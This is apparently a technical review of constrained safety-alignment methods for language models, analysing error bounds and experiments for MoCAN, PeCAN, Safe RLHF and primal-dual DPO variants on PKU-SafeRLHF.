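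*Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* argues that methods that train three models use too much memory. Its main text lists the three as a reward model, a cost model and a final policy, which fits Safe RLHF, constrained DPO and MoCAN. A table in its appendix extends the objection to PeCAN, which also trains three models, all of them policies.

The complaint about memory is weaker, because PeCAN can train its models one after another and store their log-probabilities. Safe RLHF needs its score models available throughout training because it keeps generating new responses. Huang and colleagues aligned each of their models in about 15 hours on a single GPU with 48 gigabytes of memory, training only small low-rank adapters on a shared base model. PeCAN's main drawback is the time the extra runs take.

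The proposed alternative trains $\pi_r$ with DPO and then fits the final policy to the safety labels with a rearranged loss. In that loss the reference model cancels, which leaves

$$-\log\sigma\!\left(\frac{\beta}{\lambda}\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_{\text{safer}}|x)}{\pi_r(y_{\text{safer}}|x)}-\frac{\beta}{\lambda}\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_{\text{other}}|x)}{\pi_r(y_{\text{other}}|x)}\right).$$

This is the safety step of stepwise alignment. It needs only two models, but only when $\lambda$ is given. To find the multiplier, the full algorithm repeats the second fit and collects human judgments of new responses after each round. The experiments either fix $\lambda$ at 1, 2, 3 or 4 or adjust it with a ready-made cost model, which is a third trained model.

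A developer can still avoid the separate safety model by combining the two approaches. The second fit uses a guess $\lambda_0$ for the multiplier and yields a policy $\pi_{\lambda_0}$. If both fits are exact, $\frac{\beta}{\lambda_0}\log(\pi_{\lambda_0}/\pi_r)$ equals the safety score up to a function of the prompt, so it can replace PeCAN's implicit score in the dual. The developer can then compute the right multiplier for any margin from stored samples. If the guess was close enough, two runs suffice. Otherwise, the developer adds a third run at the corrected multiplier, and the total training is still no more than PeCAN requires.

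## What is proved about the resulting policy

The multiplier that minimizes the dual function gives the exact solution to the constrained problem if the scores are correct and the network can represent every policy. Neither condition holds in practice, and two theorems bound the resulting errors separately. Huang and colleagues allow wrong scores but assume an unrestricted policy, while Zhang and colleagues allow a limited network but assume correct scores. Both theorems show what the errors depend on, but their bounds are usually too loose to certify a real model.

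### Wrong scores

Suppose a developer uses estimates $\hat r$ and $\hat g$ of the true scores, and let $e = g-\hat g$ be the error in the safety score. Huang and colleagues measure this error on pairs of responses that the reference model gives independently to the same prompt:

$$\mathbb{E}_{x;\;y_1,y_0\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot|x)}\Big[\big(e(x,y_1)-e(x,y_0)\big)^2\Big]\;\le\;\varepsilon_g^2.$$

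$\varepsilon_r$ is defined for the reward in the same way. Only differences in error between responses to the same prompt matter, so an error that depends only on the prompt counts as zero. This suits scores learned from comparisons. The left side is twice the average variance of $e$ among responses to the same prompt. If the safety model in the three-response example gives B a score of 0.9 instead of 1, this variance is 0.0021 and $\varepsilon_g$ is about 0.065.

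A score model depends on random preference data, so the condition holds only with some probability $1-\delta$, and the guarantees hold with the same probability. If the model is chosen by maximum likelihood from a finite set of candidate functions, a known result gives $\varepsilon^2$ of order $\log(\text{number of candidates}/\delta)/N$, where $N$ is the number of labelled pairs. Halving $\varepsilon$ therefore takes about four times as many labelled pairs.

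The constant in this rate can be very large. In *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment*, the corresponding bound contains the factor $e^{z}+e^{-z}+2$, where $z$ is the largest possible score. With scores up to 20, this factor is about 485 million. The factor is this large because annotators almost always pick the same response when two responses have very different scores, so their labels carry little information about the size of the difference.

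Let $\hat\pi$ be the exact solution of the constrained problem under the estimated scores, and let $\pi^*$ be the solution under the true ones. The bounds use the average squared probability ratio $\rho(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})^2]$, which also determines the effective sample size. Huang and colleagues prove that

$$\mathbb{E}_{\hat\pi}[g]-\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[g]\;\ge\; b-\frac{1+\sqrt{\rho(\hat\pi)}}{\sqrt2}\,\varepsilon_g,$$

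$$J(\hat\pi)\;\ge\; J(\pi^*)-\frac{\sqrt{\rho(\hat\pi)}+\sqrt{\rho(\pi^*)}}{\sqrt2}\,\varepsilon_r,$$

where $J$ is the KL-penalized reward. (They write the factors with a $\chi^2$-divergence $D_2$, which is half the usual one, so $1+2D_2=\rho$.)

The proof is short. Subtract from $e$ its average over the reference model's responses to each prompt, and call the result $\tilde e$. The policy $\hat\pi$ meets the margin under the estimated scores, so its true safety gain is at least $b+\mathbb{E}_{\hat\pi}[\tilde e]-\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[\tilde e]$. The accuracy condition limits $\tilde e$ only on the reference model's responses, where its average square is at most $\varepsilon_g^2/2$. A change of measure extends this limit to $\hat\pi$:

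$$\big|\mathbb{E}_{\hat\pi}[\tilde e]\big|=\left|\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\!\left[\frac{\hat\pi}{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\,\tilde e\right]\right|\;\le\;\sqrt{\rho(\hat\pi)}\;\frac{\varepsilon_g}{\sqrt2}.$$

The last step is the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality. The bound on the objective follows in the same way from the error in the reward.

The constraint bound can be tighter. By construction, $\tilde e$ averages to zero under the reference model, so the term that produces the 1 in the numerator vanishes. Replacing the ratio $\hat\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}}$ with $\hat\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}}-1$ then leaves the average unchanged and reduces the shortfall to at most

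$$\sqrt{\frac{\rho(\hat\pi)-1}{2}}\;\varepsilon_g.$$

Unlike the published bound, the tighter bound goes to zero as the policy approaches the reference model. In the example with B's score off by 0.1, the true and estimated safety gains of $\hat\pi$ differ by 0.0298. The tighter bound on this difference is 0.0305, and the published one is 0.101.

### How large the factor can be

The factor $\sqrt\rho$ is 1.2 in the three-response example but can be much larger. If the combined reward $r+\lambda g$ varies by at most $S$ among the responses to a prompt, $\rho$ can be as large as about $e^{S/\beta}/4$. With $S=2$ and $\beta=0.1$, $\sqrt\rho$ can reach about 11,000. Huang and colleagues point out that the divergences are finite when the scores are bounded, but a bound with a factor this large doesn't help a developer.

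$\rho$ is also at least the exponential of the policy's KL divergence from the reference model, so $\sqrt\rho$ is at least 12 for a policy 5 nats away. With $\varepsilon_g=1$, either version of the constraint bound then allows a shortfall of about 9 points or more, which exceeds the largest margin in Huang and colleagues' experiments.

The exponential growth partly reflects errors that can really occur. Suppose the reference model gives one particular response once in 10,000 draws, the safety model overrates it by 10 points, and all other scores are correct. The error on random pairs is small, with $\varepsilon_g\approx0.14$. But a policy that nearly always gives this response is about 10 points less safe than estimated, and the tighter bound also gives 10.

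Training may well produce such a policy. The KL penalty for always giving the response is $\beta\log 10{,}000\approx9.2\beta$. At $\beta=0.1$ this is 0.92 units of reward, while the overrating adds 10 units to the combined reward at $\lambda=1$. At $\beta=1$ the penalty of 9.2 would almost cancel the false gain. A low average error on the reference model's responses therefore gives little protection when $\beta$ is small.

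### When the true optimum looks infeasible

The bound on the objective needs the additional assumption that $\pi^*$ still meets the margin under the estimated scores. *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* calls this assumption hard to verify. The assumption is also fragile because $\pi^*$ meets the true margin exactly when the constraint binds, so any error that understates its safety gain makes it infeasible under the estimated scores.

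This happens in the example when the safety model gives B a score of 0.9. The optimal policy produces B more often than the reference model does, so its estimated gain is 0.470, below the required 0.5. The developer then solves a stricter problem than intended. The multiplier rises from 1.195 to 1.287, the true safety gain rises to 0.530, and the objective falls from 0.901 to 0.863. The reward model is exact here, so $\varepsilon_r=0$ and the theorem would guarantee no loss if its assumption held.

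Comparing $\hat\pi$ with the optimum for a slightly higher margin repairs the argument. Let $P(b)$ be the best objective at a true margin of $b$, and suppose that the estimated scores understate the safety gain of the relevant policies by at most $\Delta$. The true optimum for the margin $b+\Delta$ then has an estimated gain of at least $b$, so it is feasible in the problem that the developer solves. Therefore

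$$J(\hat\pi)\;\ge\;P(b+\Delta)-(\text{reward error})\;\ge\;P(b)-\lambda^*_{b+\Delta}\,\Delta-(\text{reward error}),$$

where $\lambda^*_{b+\Delta}$ is the optimal multiplier for the higher margin. The second step holds because $P$ is concave and its slope is minus the optimal multiplier. For small $\Delta$, the loss is about $\lambda^*\Delta$. In the example, $\Delta$ is about 0.0315, which predicts a loss of 0.038 and matches the actual loss.

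If the safety model instead overstates the gain, $\hat\pi$ misses the true margin. A developer who knows $\Delta$ can guard against this by solving the problem with a margin of $b+\Delta$. The error could still go in either direction, so the guaranteed objective falls by up to about $2\lambda^*\Delta$. This fix also requires $b+2\Delta$ to stay below the largest attainable margin, a condition that will often fail if $\Delta$ comes from the exponential bound.

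### Limited networks

Zhang and colleagues describe a network's limits with a single number, the parametrization gap $\nu$. For every possible policy $\pi$, some setting of the network's weights must give a policy $\pi_\theta$ that satisfies, on every prompt,

$$\sum_y\big|\pi_\theta(y|x)-\pi(y|x)\big|\le\nu,\qquad \big|\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})-\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})\big|\le\nu.$$

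This condition is demanding. Suppose a policy always gives one response, to which the reference model assigns a probability of $e^{-300}$, which is plausible for an answer of a few hundred tokens. The policy's KL divergence from the reference model is then 300 nats. A network that gives the same response 99% of the time, and otherwise behaves like the reference model, has a KL divergence about 3 nats lower, so even this network fails the condition for $\nu=0.01$.

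Zhang and colleagues consider a small gap reasonable because large transformers can approximate any function from sequences to sequences, and because aligned models usually stay near the reference model. The first argument applies to networks with enough free parameters, but their experiments train only rank-8 adapters. The second does not support a small gap as defined, because the definition covers all policies, including those far from the reference model.

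When the network is limited, $\lambda^*$ may no longer be the right multiplier. The best value of the Lagrangian that the network can reach, $D_{\text{net}}(\lambda)$, can have its minimum at a different multiplier from $D$. For example, the network that could only change how often it answers or refuses needed a multiplier of 2.73, while $\lambda^*$ was 1.195.

The two dual functions nevertheless stay close if $\nu$ is small. Zhang and colleagues prove that

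$$0\;\le\;D(\lambda)-D_{\text{net}}(\lambda)\;\le\;(M+\beta+M\lambda)\,\nu,$$

where $M$ bounds both $|r|$ and $|h|$, and $h$ is the safety score after subtracting the reference average and the margin. The difference is never negative because the unrestricted problem includes every policy the network can express. For the upper bound, replace the best unrestricted policy with its nearest network policy. The reward falls by at most $M\nu$, the safety term by at most $\lambda M\nu$, and the KL penalty rises by at most $\beta\nu$.

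### The theorem for the one-shot method

Zhang and colleagues then prove what they describe as apparently the first optimality guarantee for one-shot alignment. Let $\pi_{\text{net}}$ be the policy that maximizes the Lagrangian at $\lambda^*$ among all policies the network can express. Write $\kappa=M+\beta+M\lambda^*$, and let $H$ be an upper bound on the curvature $D''$. The safety error is then at most

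$$\big|\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{net}}}[g]-\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[g]\big|\;\le\;\sqrt{2H\kappa\nu}.$$

Their proof studies how the best objective changes as the required safety changes. The identity behind the closed-form policy gives a shorter proof of the same bound. For any policy $\pi$, the shortfall in the Lagrangian is $D(\lambda)-L(\pi,\lambda)=\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_\lambda)$. Pinsker's inequality limits the summed difference between two distributions to $\sqrt{2\,\mathrm{KL}}$. If no safety score exceeds $G$ in absolute value, it follows that

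$$\big|\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[g]-\mathbb{E}_{\pi_\lambda}[g]\big|\;\le\;G\sqrt{2\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_\lambda)}\;=\;\sqrt{\frac{2G^2}{\beta}\big(D(\lambda)-L(\pi,\lambda)\big)}.$$

For $\pi_{\text{net}}$ at $\lambda^*$ the shortfall is $D(\lambda^*)-D_{\text{net}}(\lambda^*)\le\kappa\nu$, which gives the theorem with $H=G^2/\beta$. The square root appears because the Lagrangian is flat near its maximum, so a policy can lose very little of the combined objective and still differ noticeably in safety. Halving the bound on the safety error requires a network with a quarter of the gap.

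The bound on the objective needs a correction. The proof in Zhang and colleagues' appendix gives

$$\big|J(\pi_{\text{net}})-J(\pi^*)\big|\;\le\;\lambda^*\sqrt{2H\kappa\nu}+\kappa\nu,$$

but the published theorem omits the factor $\lambda^*$ in the first term. The square root is an amount of safety, and $\lambda^*$ converts it into units of reward. Their theorem for the iterated method includes the corresponding factor. For $\lambda^*$ below 1 the published bound is larger than the one they prove, so it remains true. Above 1, the proof supports only the corrected version. With a multiplier of 2, the largest that Huang and colleagues used for MoCAN, the first term doubles.

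### Putting numbers into the bound

Suppose that scores range from −20 to 20, $\lambda^*=1$, $\beta=0.1$ and $\nu=0.01$. The curvature bound is $H=G^2/\beta=4{,}000$. Taking $M=20$ gives $\kappa=40.1$, and the safety error is at most

$$\sqrt{2\cdot4{,}000\cdot40.1\cdot0.01}\;\approx\;57.$$

Two average safety scores in this range cannot differ by more than 40, so the theorem rules out nothing. The bound is even higher if $|h|$ exceeds 20, which can happen once the reference average and the margin are subtracted. To guarantee an error of at most one point, $\nu$ would have to be about three millionths.

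Most of the excess comes from the curvature bound, which assumes that half of the responses to every prompt score −20 and the other half +20. The safety gains that Huang and colleagues predicted rise by at most about 7.4 points per unit of $\lambda$ between neighbouring multipliers. If that were the largest curvature between the safety levels of the two policies, the bound would fall from 57 to 2.4 points. This figure is an estimate from 128 responses per prompt, not a guarantee. No one has measured $\nu$ for a real language model.

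Each step can be checked in the three-response example. The network that can only answer more or less often must give A more often than B, so it can never come close to the policy that always gives B. The nearest policy it can produce has a summed difference of 1.25 from that policy, so $\nu$ is at least 1.25.

| Quantity at $\lambda^*=1.195$ | Value |
|---|---|
| Actual gap between the dual functions | 0.197 |
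| Bound on that gap from $\nu$ | 6.74 |
| Actual safety error | 0.525 |
| Safety bound from the actual gap | 0.63 |
| Safety bound from $\nu$ | 3.67 |

The square-root step adds little looseness here, since it turns the actual gap of 0.197 into a bound of 0.63 on an error of 0.525. Nearly all the looseness comes from bounding the gap with $\nu$, which is a worst case over all policies, including those unrelated to the solution. Estimating the gap for the trained policy would be more useful than bounding $\nu$.

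For the iterated method, which looks for the network's own best multiplier, Zhang and colleagues prove the safety bound

$$2\sqrt{\left(H+\frac{H^2}{\mu}\right)\kappa_{\text{net}}\,\nu},$$

where $\mu$ is the curvature of $D$ at $\lambda^*$ and $\kappa_{\text{net}}$ is $\kappa$ with the network's multiplier in place of $\lambda^*$. The extra term accounts for the distance between the two multipliers. As $\mu$ cannot exceed $H$, this bound is at least twice the one-shot bound when the multipliers are equal. But the size of the bounds does not show which method is better. In the example, the iterated method's multiplier of 2.73 meets the margin exactly, while the one-shot multiplier leaves average safety 0.525 too low.

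### Convergence of the last model

Li and colleagues treat one-shot and iterated methods as versions of the same loop, which alternates between updating the policy and updating the multiplier. In each round, Safe RLHF takes a few gradient steps on the policy, while Zhang and colleagues train the policy nearly to completion. The one-shot method, which Li and colleagues call a degenerate case of the loop, uses the closed-form policy, so only the multiplier updates remain.

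They propose an optimistic version, which uses a prediction of the next gradient to reduce oscillation. In their implementation, the multiplier update uses $2g_t-g_{t-1}$, where $g_t$ is the current gradient and $g_{t-1}$ the previous one. In the toy game with the product $uv$, ordinary updates spiral away from the solution, but a hundred optimistic steps of size 0.1 reduce the distance from it to about 0.6 of its starting value.

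For unrestricted policies, Li and colleagues prove that the last policy $\pi_t$ and multiplier $\lambda_t$ converge to the solution at a geometric rate:

$$\mathbb{E}_x\big[\mathrm{KL}(\pi^*\,\|\,\pi_t)\big]+(\lambda^*-\lambda_t)^2\;\le\;C_0\,q^{\,t-1},\qquad 0<q<1,$$

with a constant $C_0$. For networks, the bound has an additional term that does not go to zero, so the theorem guarantees only that the last model ends up in a neighbourhood of the best solution in the network's class. The size of the neighbourhood depends on the error in each policy update, and it grows as $q$ approaches 1.

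The constants are again a problem, because the proof assumes that every response has probability at least $p_{\min}$ under the reference model. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens there are more than $10^{1350}$ possible responses of 300 tokens, so $p_{\min}$ must be smaller than $10^{-1350}$. In addition, the theorem is about natural policy gradient steps, which rescale each gradient by the inverse of the Fisher information matrix, but the language model experiments use PPO-style updates.

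This result covers the model that a developer would deploy after iterated training, but it is not a guarantee for MoCAN or PeCAN. Both methods find the multiplier by minimizing a fixed convex function, so there is no oscillation between policy and multiplier to suppress. The open problem for both is how far the single trained model ends up from the target.

### Errors that occur together

Each theorem allows some errors and assumes that the rest of the procedure is exact:

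| Result | Method | Errors it allows | What it takes as exact or unlimited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues | one-shot | wrong scores | multiplier, training, network |
| Zhang and colleagues, first result | one-shot | limited network | scores, multiplier, training |
| Zhang and colleagues, second result | iterated | limited network, noisy multiplier updates, training error | scores |
| Li and colleagues | optimistic iterated | inexact network updates | scores |
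| *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO* | iterated | finite preference data, sampled safety labels | network |

Zhang and colleagues' second result assumes that the noise in the multiplier updates averages to zero. It also bounds only the error of the network's exact optimum at the best multiplier found, not the error of the imperfectly trained model the developer would deploy.

The last result in the table applies to a policy drawn at random from all the rounds. Its bound has one term for the number of rounds, others for the sampled safety labels, and others for how well the preference data cover the responses of the policies involved. The bound also grows with the square root of the number of possible prompt-response pairs, because the analysis treats each pair's score as a separate unknown, and this makes the bound astronomically large for language models. An extension that collects new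 preference data during training removes the dependence on coverage but not the dependence on the number of pairs. The paper leaves networks with limited capacity to future work.

None of these results covers the complete one-shot procedure, in which the developer estimates $\hat\lambda$ from a finite and biased sample and then fits a network imperfectly with DPO. The separate arguments do combine into a bound. For any trained policy $\pi$, the true safety gain is at least

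$$b\;-\;H\,|\hat\lambda-\lambda^*|\;-\;\sqrt{2H\big(D(\hat\lambda)-L(\pi,\hat\lambda)\big)}\;-\;\sqrt{\frac{\rho(\pi)-1}{2}}\;\varepsilon_g,$$

where $H=G^2/\beta$, and $D$, $L$ and $\lambda^*$ refer to the estimated scores. The first loss comes from the wrong multiplier, the second from imperfect training or a limited network, and the third from errors in the safety model. If $\hat\lambda$ is too high instead of too low, the first loss disappears.

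This inequality is true, but it leaves two difficult questions open: how far $\hat\lambda$ can be from $\lambda^*$ for a given number of prompts and responses, and how large the shortfall $D-L$ can be after DPO. Huang and colleagues cite convergence results for similar estimators in statistics but derive no rate for their own. A low DPO loss does not guarantee a small shortfall, because the loss does not determine the probabilities of responses that the training pairs do not link.

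A developer can avoid part of this problem by sampling responses from the trained model and scoring them. This shows directly whether the model meets the margin under the estimated safety score, so the first two losses no longer matter for the constraint. Human labels on the same responses would also reveal the safety model's errors on the trained policy's own outputs, without the factor $\sqrt\rho$ from the change of measure.

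Checking the objective is harder. By weak duality, a policy that meets the margin loses at most $D(\hat\lambda)-J(\pi)$ compared with the best possible policy. The developer can estimate $J(\pi)$ from the trained model's rewards and log-probabilities. But the sample estimate of $D$ tends to be too low, so the calculated bound on the loss can be too low as well.

The theorem on wrong scores applies to PeCAN in principle, because PeCAN's implicit scores may differ from the true ones by any function of the prompt. The developer would still need to know the errors in these scores, and the theorem again assumes an exact final policy. Zhang and colleagues list the optimality of preference-based methods as an open problem, along with robustness and the number of samples needed.

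All of these guarantees also apply only to averages over one fixed distribution of prompts. If users send a different mix of prompts after deployment, the trained model can fall short of its safety margin even when the scores, the multiplier and the training are exact.

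## What the experiments show

Two papers measure whether a model trained at a precomputed multiplier reaches its safety margin, with different results. Huang and colleagues found gains within about 0.4 points of the predictions. Zhang and colleagues started from the same model, dataset and score models, but found that the one-shot method missed its margin by up to 2.7 points. They also found that correcting the multiplier during training roughly halved the average miss.

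### Predicted and measured safety gains

The reference model in both papers is Alpaca-7b-reproduced, which gives both harmless and harmful answers. The prompts and response pairs come from PKU-SafeRLHF-30K, which includes a test set of about 3,000 pairs. The reward and safety scores come from the Beaver models released with Safe RLHF.

Huang and colleagues used MoCAN to train a model at each of eight multipliers, with $\beta=0.1$. They sampled two responses to every test prompt, scored them, and compared the average score with the reference model's. The 95% intervals come from 1,000 bootstrap resamples.

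| $\lambda$ | Predicted safety gain | 95% interval for the trained model | Midpoint minus prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | −1.42 | −1.48 to −0.90 | +0.23 |
| 0.35 | 0.09 | 0.02 to 0.67 | +0.26 |
| 0.50 | 1.20 | 1.24 to 1.91 | +0.38 |
| 0.75 | 2.82 | 2.49 to 3.07 | −0.04 |
| 0.90 | 3.47 | 3.61 to 4.14 | +0.41 |
| 1.13 | 4.24 | 3.89 to 4.38 | −0.11 |
| 1.25 | 4.54 | 4.10 to 4.67 | −0.16 |
| 2.00 | 5.39 | 5.00 to 5.39 | −0.20 |

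Six of the eight predictions lie within the intervals, though the last of these is exactly on the edge. At $\lambda=0.50$ and 0.90, the trained models were safer than predicted, which satisfies the constraint but probably makes them somewhat less helpful. The slope of the predicted curve suggests that multipliers about 0.05 and 0.1 lower, respectively, would have been enough. At the three largest multipliers, the midpoints are slightly below the predictions, so those models may have missed their margins by 0.1 to 0.2 points. These errors are small compared with the curve's 6.8-point range.

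The intervals account for the choice of test prompts and responses, but not for variation from retraining the same model. Both the predicted curve and the ideal response to $\lambda$ are smooth, but the errors at neighbouring multipliers go from +0.38 to −0.04 to +0.41, which suggests that results vary by a few tenths of a point between training runs.

### Comparisons with other methods

Huang and colleagues also asked GPT-4-turbo to compare each trained model's responses with the reference model's. The safety prompts came from the Safe RLHF work, and the helpfulness prompts were everyday requests from AlpacaEval. They compared MoCAN and PeCAN with DPO on helpfulness labels alone, DPO on safety labels alone, and Safe RLHF. At any given win rate on helpfulness, MoCAN had the highest win rate on safety. PeCAN, with its less accurate implicit scores, did slightly worse.

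Two details weaken this evidence. MoCAN was compared with Beaver v1.0, the Safe RLHF model from the first of that project's three rounds, and not with the strongest version. The safety instructions to GPT-4-turbo, the judge, list fourteen kinds of harm to check for, but they open with a request to evaluate "helpfulness and quality" and tell it to favour the response that better follows the user's instructions. The safety win rates therefore partly measure helpfulness.

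*Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment*, a paper by another group, compares its new method, PD-DPO, with PeCAN and other methods, using the Beaver models to score every response. It tests PeCAN with $\lambda=3.2$, which it describes as the best-performing version from Huang and colleagues' paper. PD-DPO scored better than all the others on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that people often answer with popular misconceptions. On the PKU-SafeRLHF test prompts, PD-DPO with a multiplier of 2, 3 or 4 scored better than PeCAN, about the same as a variant of stepwise alignment, and worse than Beaver v3, the final Safe RLHF model.

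That comparison doesn't test the dual calculation, because it sets no margin for PeCAN to meet and omits MoCAN. But in another of its results, less than an hour of further training with a multiplier adjusted to the measured cost considerably improved the scores of the PD-DPO model with $\lambda=2$. Zhang and colleagues tried the same kind of correction on the one-shot method.

### One-shot and iterated training at higher margins

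Zhang and colleagues aimed for margins from 3 to 9. They trained their one-shot models for four epochs (passes through the data) at a fixed multiplier. They also trained their iterated models for four epochs, starting from the same multiplier, but between epochs they sampled 64 responses to each of 600 prompts from the current model, measured its safety gain, corrected the multiplier, and relabelled the training pairs.

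The table gives the average gains over the reference model. The 95% intervals for safety are about ±0.3 to ±0.4 points for the one-shot values and ±0.4 to ±0.7 points for the iterated ones.

| Required safety gain | One-shot: safety | One-shot: helpfulness | Iterated: safety | Iterated: helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.35 | 7.33 | 3.47 | 9.27 |
| 4 | 1.88 | 7.48 | 3.47 | 9.27 |
| 5 | 2.29 | 7.25 | 5.76 | 9.77 |
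| 6 | 5.23 | 8.43 | 6.15 | 8.85 |
| 7 | 6.50 | 6.93 | 7.14 | 8.63 |
| 8 | 9.29 | 4.39 | 8.73 | 7.04 |
| 9 | 9.57 | 4.27 | 11.42 | 6.88 |

The one-shot models fell short of every margin from 3 to 7 and overshot the margins of 8 and 9. When the margin was 3, the gain was almost zero. The average miss was 1.5 points for the one-shot method and 0.7 for the iterated one. Nearly half of the iterated method's total miss came from a single model, which overshot the margin of 9 by 2.4 points.

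The iterated results for margins of 3 and 4 are identical to three decimal places, including their intervals. Separate training runs are unlikely to produce such a match, so either both rows describe the same model or one of them is a copying error. At most six distinct results therefore support the claim that the iterated method tracks its target.

Iterated training also gave a better trade-off between helpfulness and safety than one-shot training. At a helpfulness gain of about 6.9, the iterated model gained 11.4 points of safety, compared with 6.5 for the one-shot model. The iterated model scored higher on both at six of the seven margins. At the remaining margin, 8, it was 2.7 points more helpful but 0.6 points less safe.

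A better multiplier alone is unlikely to explain this. For exact optima, raising $\lambda$ increases safety and lowers the KL-penalized reward, so it moves the model along the trade-off curve without improving the curve. Other differences between the iterated and one-shot models could matter. The iterated models get new random labels in each epoch, while a one-shot run can repeat the same labels four times and drive the log-ratios past their targets. If each round also restarts the learning-rate schedule, the later epochs change the weights more. Training with a constant multiplier, but with the same relabeling and learning-rate schedule as the iterated runs, would separate these effects from the correction of $\lambda$.

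Variation between training runs may also be large. Raising the one-shot target from 5 to 6 increased safety by 2.9 points and helpfulness by 1.2, but a larger multiplier should not normally improve both scores by that much.

### Why the two papers disagree

The higher margins in Zhang and colleagues' experiments do not explain the disagreement. Both papers cover gains between 3 and 5.4. In that range, Huang and colleagues' models came within about 0.4 points of the prediction, while Zhang and colleagues' one-shot models fell 2.1 to 2.7 points short.

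The prediction errors also follow different patterns in the two studies. Across Huang and colleagues' eight multipliers, the measured gain rises by 6.4 points, close to the predicted 6.8. Across Zhang and colleagues' seven margins, the one-shot models' gain rises by 9.2 points while the required gain rises by 6, so these models responded to the multiplier much more strongly than the calculation predicted.

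Most of the training settings are the same:

| Setting | Huang and colleagues | Zhang and colleagues, one-shot |
|---|---|---|
| $\beta$ | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Peak learning rate | 0.0005 | 0.0005 |
| Rank of the low-rank adapters | 8 | 8 |
| Epochs | 3 | 4 |
| Pairs per weight update | 16 | 32 |
| Approximate number of updates | 4,600 | 3,400 |

Fewer updates might leave a model short of its target, but they would not also make it overshoot at large margins. The sample size could explain some of the overshoot. Zhang and colleagues judged 64 responses per prompt enough to estimate the multiplier, but Huang and colleagues found that using fewer than about 100 made the estimate too high, mostly at large margins. Overestimating the multiplier would not explain the shortfalls at small margins.

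The scores suggest a more basic difference. Huang and colleagues' safety scores range from about −20 to 20, while Zhang and colleagues plot theirs on an axis from −50 to 30 and mention responses that score below −20. When Zhang and colleagues vary the number of prompts, their estimated multipliers for margins from 1 to 10 lie between roughly 0.2 and 1.2. But Huang and colleagues predict a gain of only 4.54 for a multiplier of 1.25, and only 5.39 for a multiplier of 2.

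The same score models, applied to samples from the same reference model, should give nearly the same curve, so something else in the two pipelines must differ, such as the prompt template, the selection of prompts or the way long responses are cut off. Neither paper identifies the difference. A wider spread of scores also effectively weakens the KL penalty. If every score difference doubled, $\beta=0.1$ would have the effect that $\beta=0.05$ has now, and a sample of 64 responses would represent the optimal policy even less well.

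The agreement in Huang and colleagues' experiments may also depend on two errors that offset each other. At $\beta=0.1$, the estimate from 128 samples and the trained model probably both fall well short of the exact optimum. A different score range, sample size or training length could break the agreement, which might explain Zhang and colleagues' results. This explanation is untested, but a developer could easily test it by repeating the experiment at $\beta=1$, where the sample represents the optimum much better.

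The theory for networks of limited capacity gives a bound of order $\sqrt{\nu}$, which allows errors in either direction. But the two papers train adapters of the same rank on the same base model, so network capacity alone cannot explain why only one found a close match.

### Running time

Huang and colleagues report a running time at least 25% shorter than that of earlier methods. They inferred this figure by comparing their own time, about 15 hours per model on a single A6000 graphics card, with the 20 hours per run that Moskovitz and colleagues reported on a faster A100. Nobody ran the two methods side by side, and Moskovitz and colleagues trained GPT-2, a much smaller model, on a different task. Safe RLHF does not report a running time, so Huang and colleagues guessed 40 to 60 hours from the size of its dataset.

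Huang and colleagues do not say whether the 15 hours include generating and scoring the 128,000 stored responses. On three A6000s, Zhang and colleagues needed 30 minutes to generate 38,400 responses and 20 minutes to score them, or 2.5 GPU-hours in total. At that speed, 128,000 responses would take about 8 GPU-hours. Three epochs of training would take about 10 GPU-hours at the speed Zhang and colleagues report, so the 15 hours could either include or exclude generating and scoring. The developer has to do this sampling only once, however many margins they try.

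Zhang and colleagues offer a direct comparison between one-shot and iterated training:

| Step | One-shot | Iterated |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling and scoring | 50 minutes | 200 minutes |
| Four epochs of DPO | 160 minutes | 160 minutes |
| Total for one margin | 3.5 hours | 6 hours |
| Total for seven margins | 19.5 hours | 37 hours |

The last row follows from the others, since the one-shot method can reuse its first sample for every margin, while the iterated method has to sample from each new model. For a single margin, the three corrections add 150 minutes, slightly less time than another training run takes. If a one-shot model misses its margin and the developer has to retrain it, the iterated method would have been no slower.

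### Two requirements at once

Zhang and colleagues also tested the iterated method with two constraints, harmlessness and humor. They fine-tuned Llama 2-7B on Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset of conversations to get a reference model, then trained it for three rounds at each of 14 combinations of margins. Small GPT-2-based models scored helpfulness and harmlessness, and a classifier scored humor. They used 2,000 test prompts for the evaluation, with two responses to each.

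| Required harmlessness, humor | Measured harmlessness | Measured humor | Change in helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20, 0.20 | 0.13 | 0.04 | +1.11 |
| 0.30, 1.20 | 0.18 | 0.94 | +0.84 |
| 0.50, 0.50 | 0.54 | 0.56 | +0.78 |
| 0.70, 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.26 | +0.60 |
| 0.95, 0.55 | 1.03 | 0.58 | +0.27 |
| 1.00, 1.00 | 1.08 | 1.21 | −0.02 |

Average harmlessness and average humor both reached their targets in seven of the 14 cases. In four others the shortfall was below 0.04, within the measurement error. The average miss was 0.05 for harmlessness and 0.09 for humor. As the requirements became stricter, the gain in helpfulness shrank from 1.11 to zero.

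The model trained for margins of 1 and 1 gained 1.08 in harmlessness and 1.21 in humor, which is also enough to meet margins of 0.30 and 1.20. The network was therefore able to meet those margins, and training for them more likely failed because three rounds did not bring the multipliers to the right values.

Zhang and colleagues report no one-shot models for this task. The results support using separate multipliers for separate requirements, but they do not show that a developer can rely on two multipliers calculated before training.

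### The score models as judges

In the main experiments of both papers, the same safety model helps to set the multiplier, label the training pairs and grade the result. This is appropriate for checking the dual calculation, because the calculation only predicts the average of that model's score. But the results are weak evidence of safety, because any harmful answers that the safety model overrates count as an improvement in the final evaluation.

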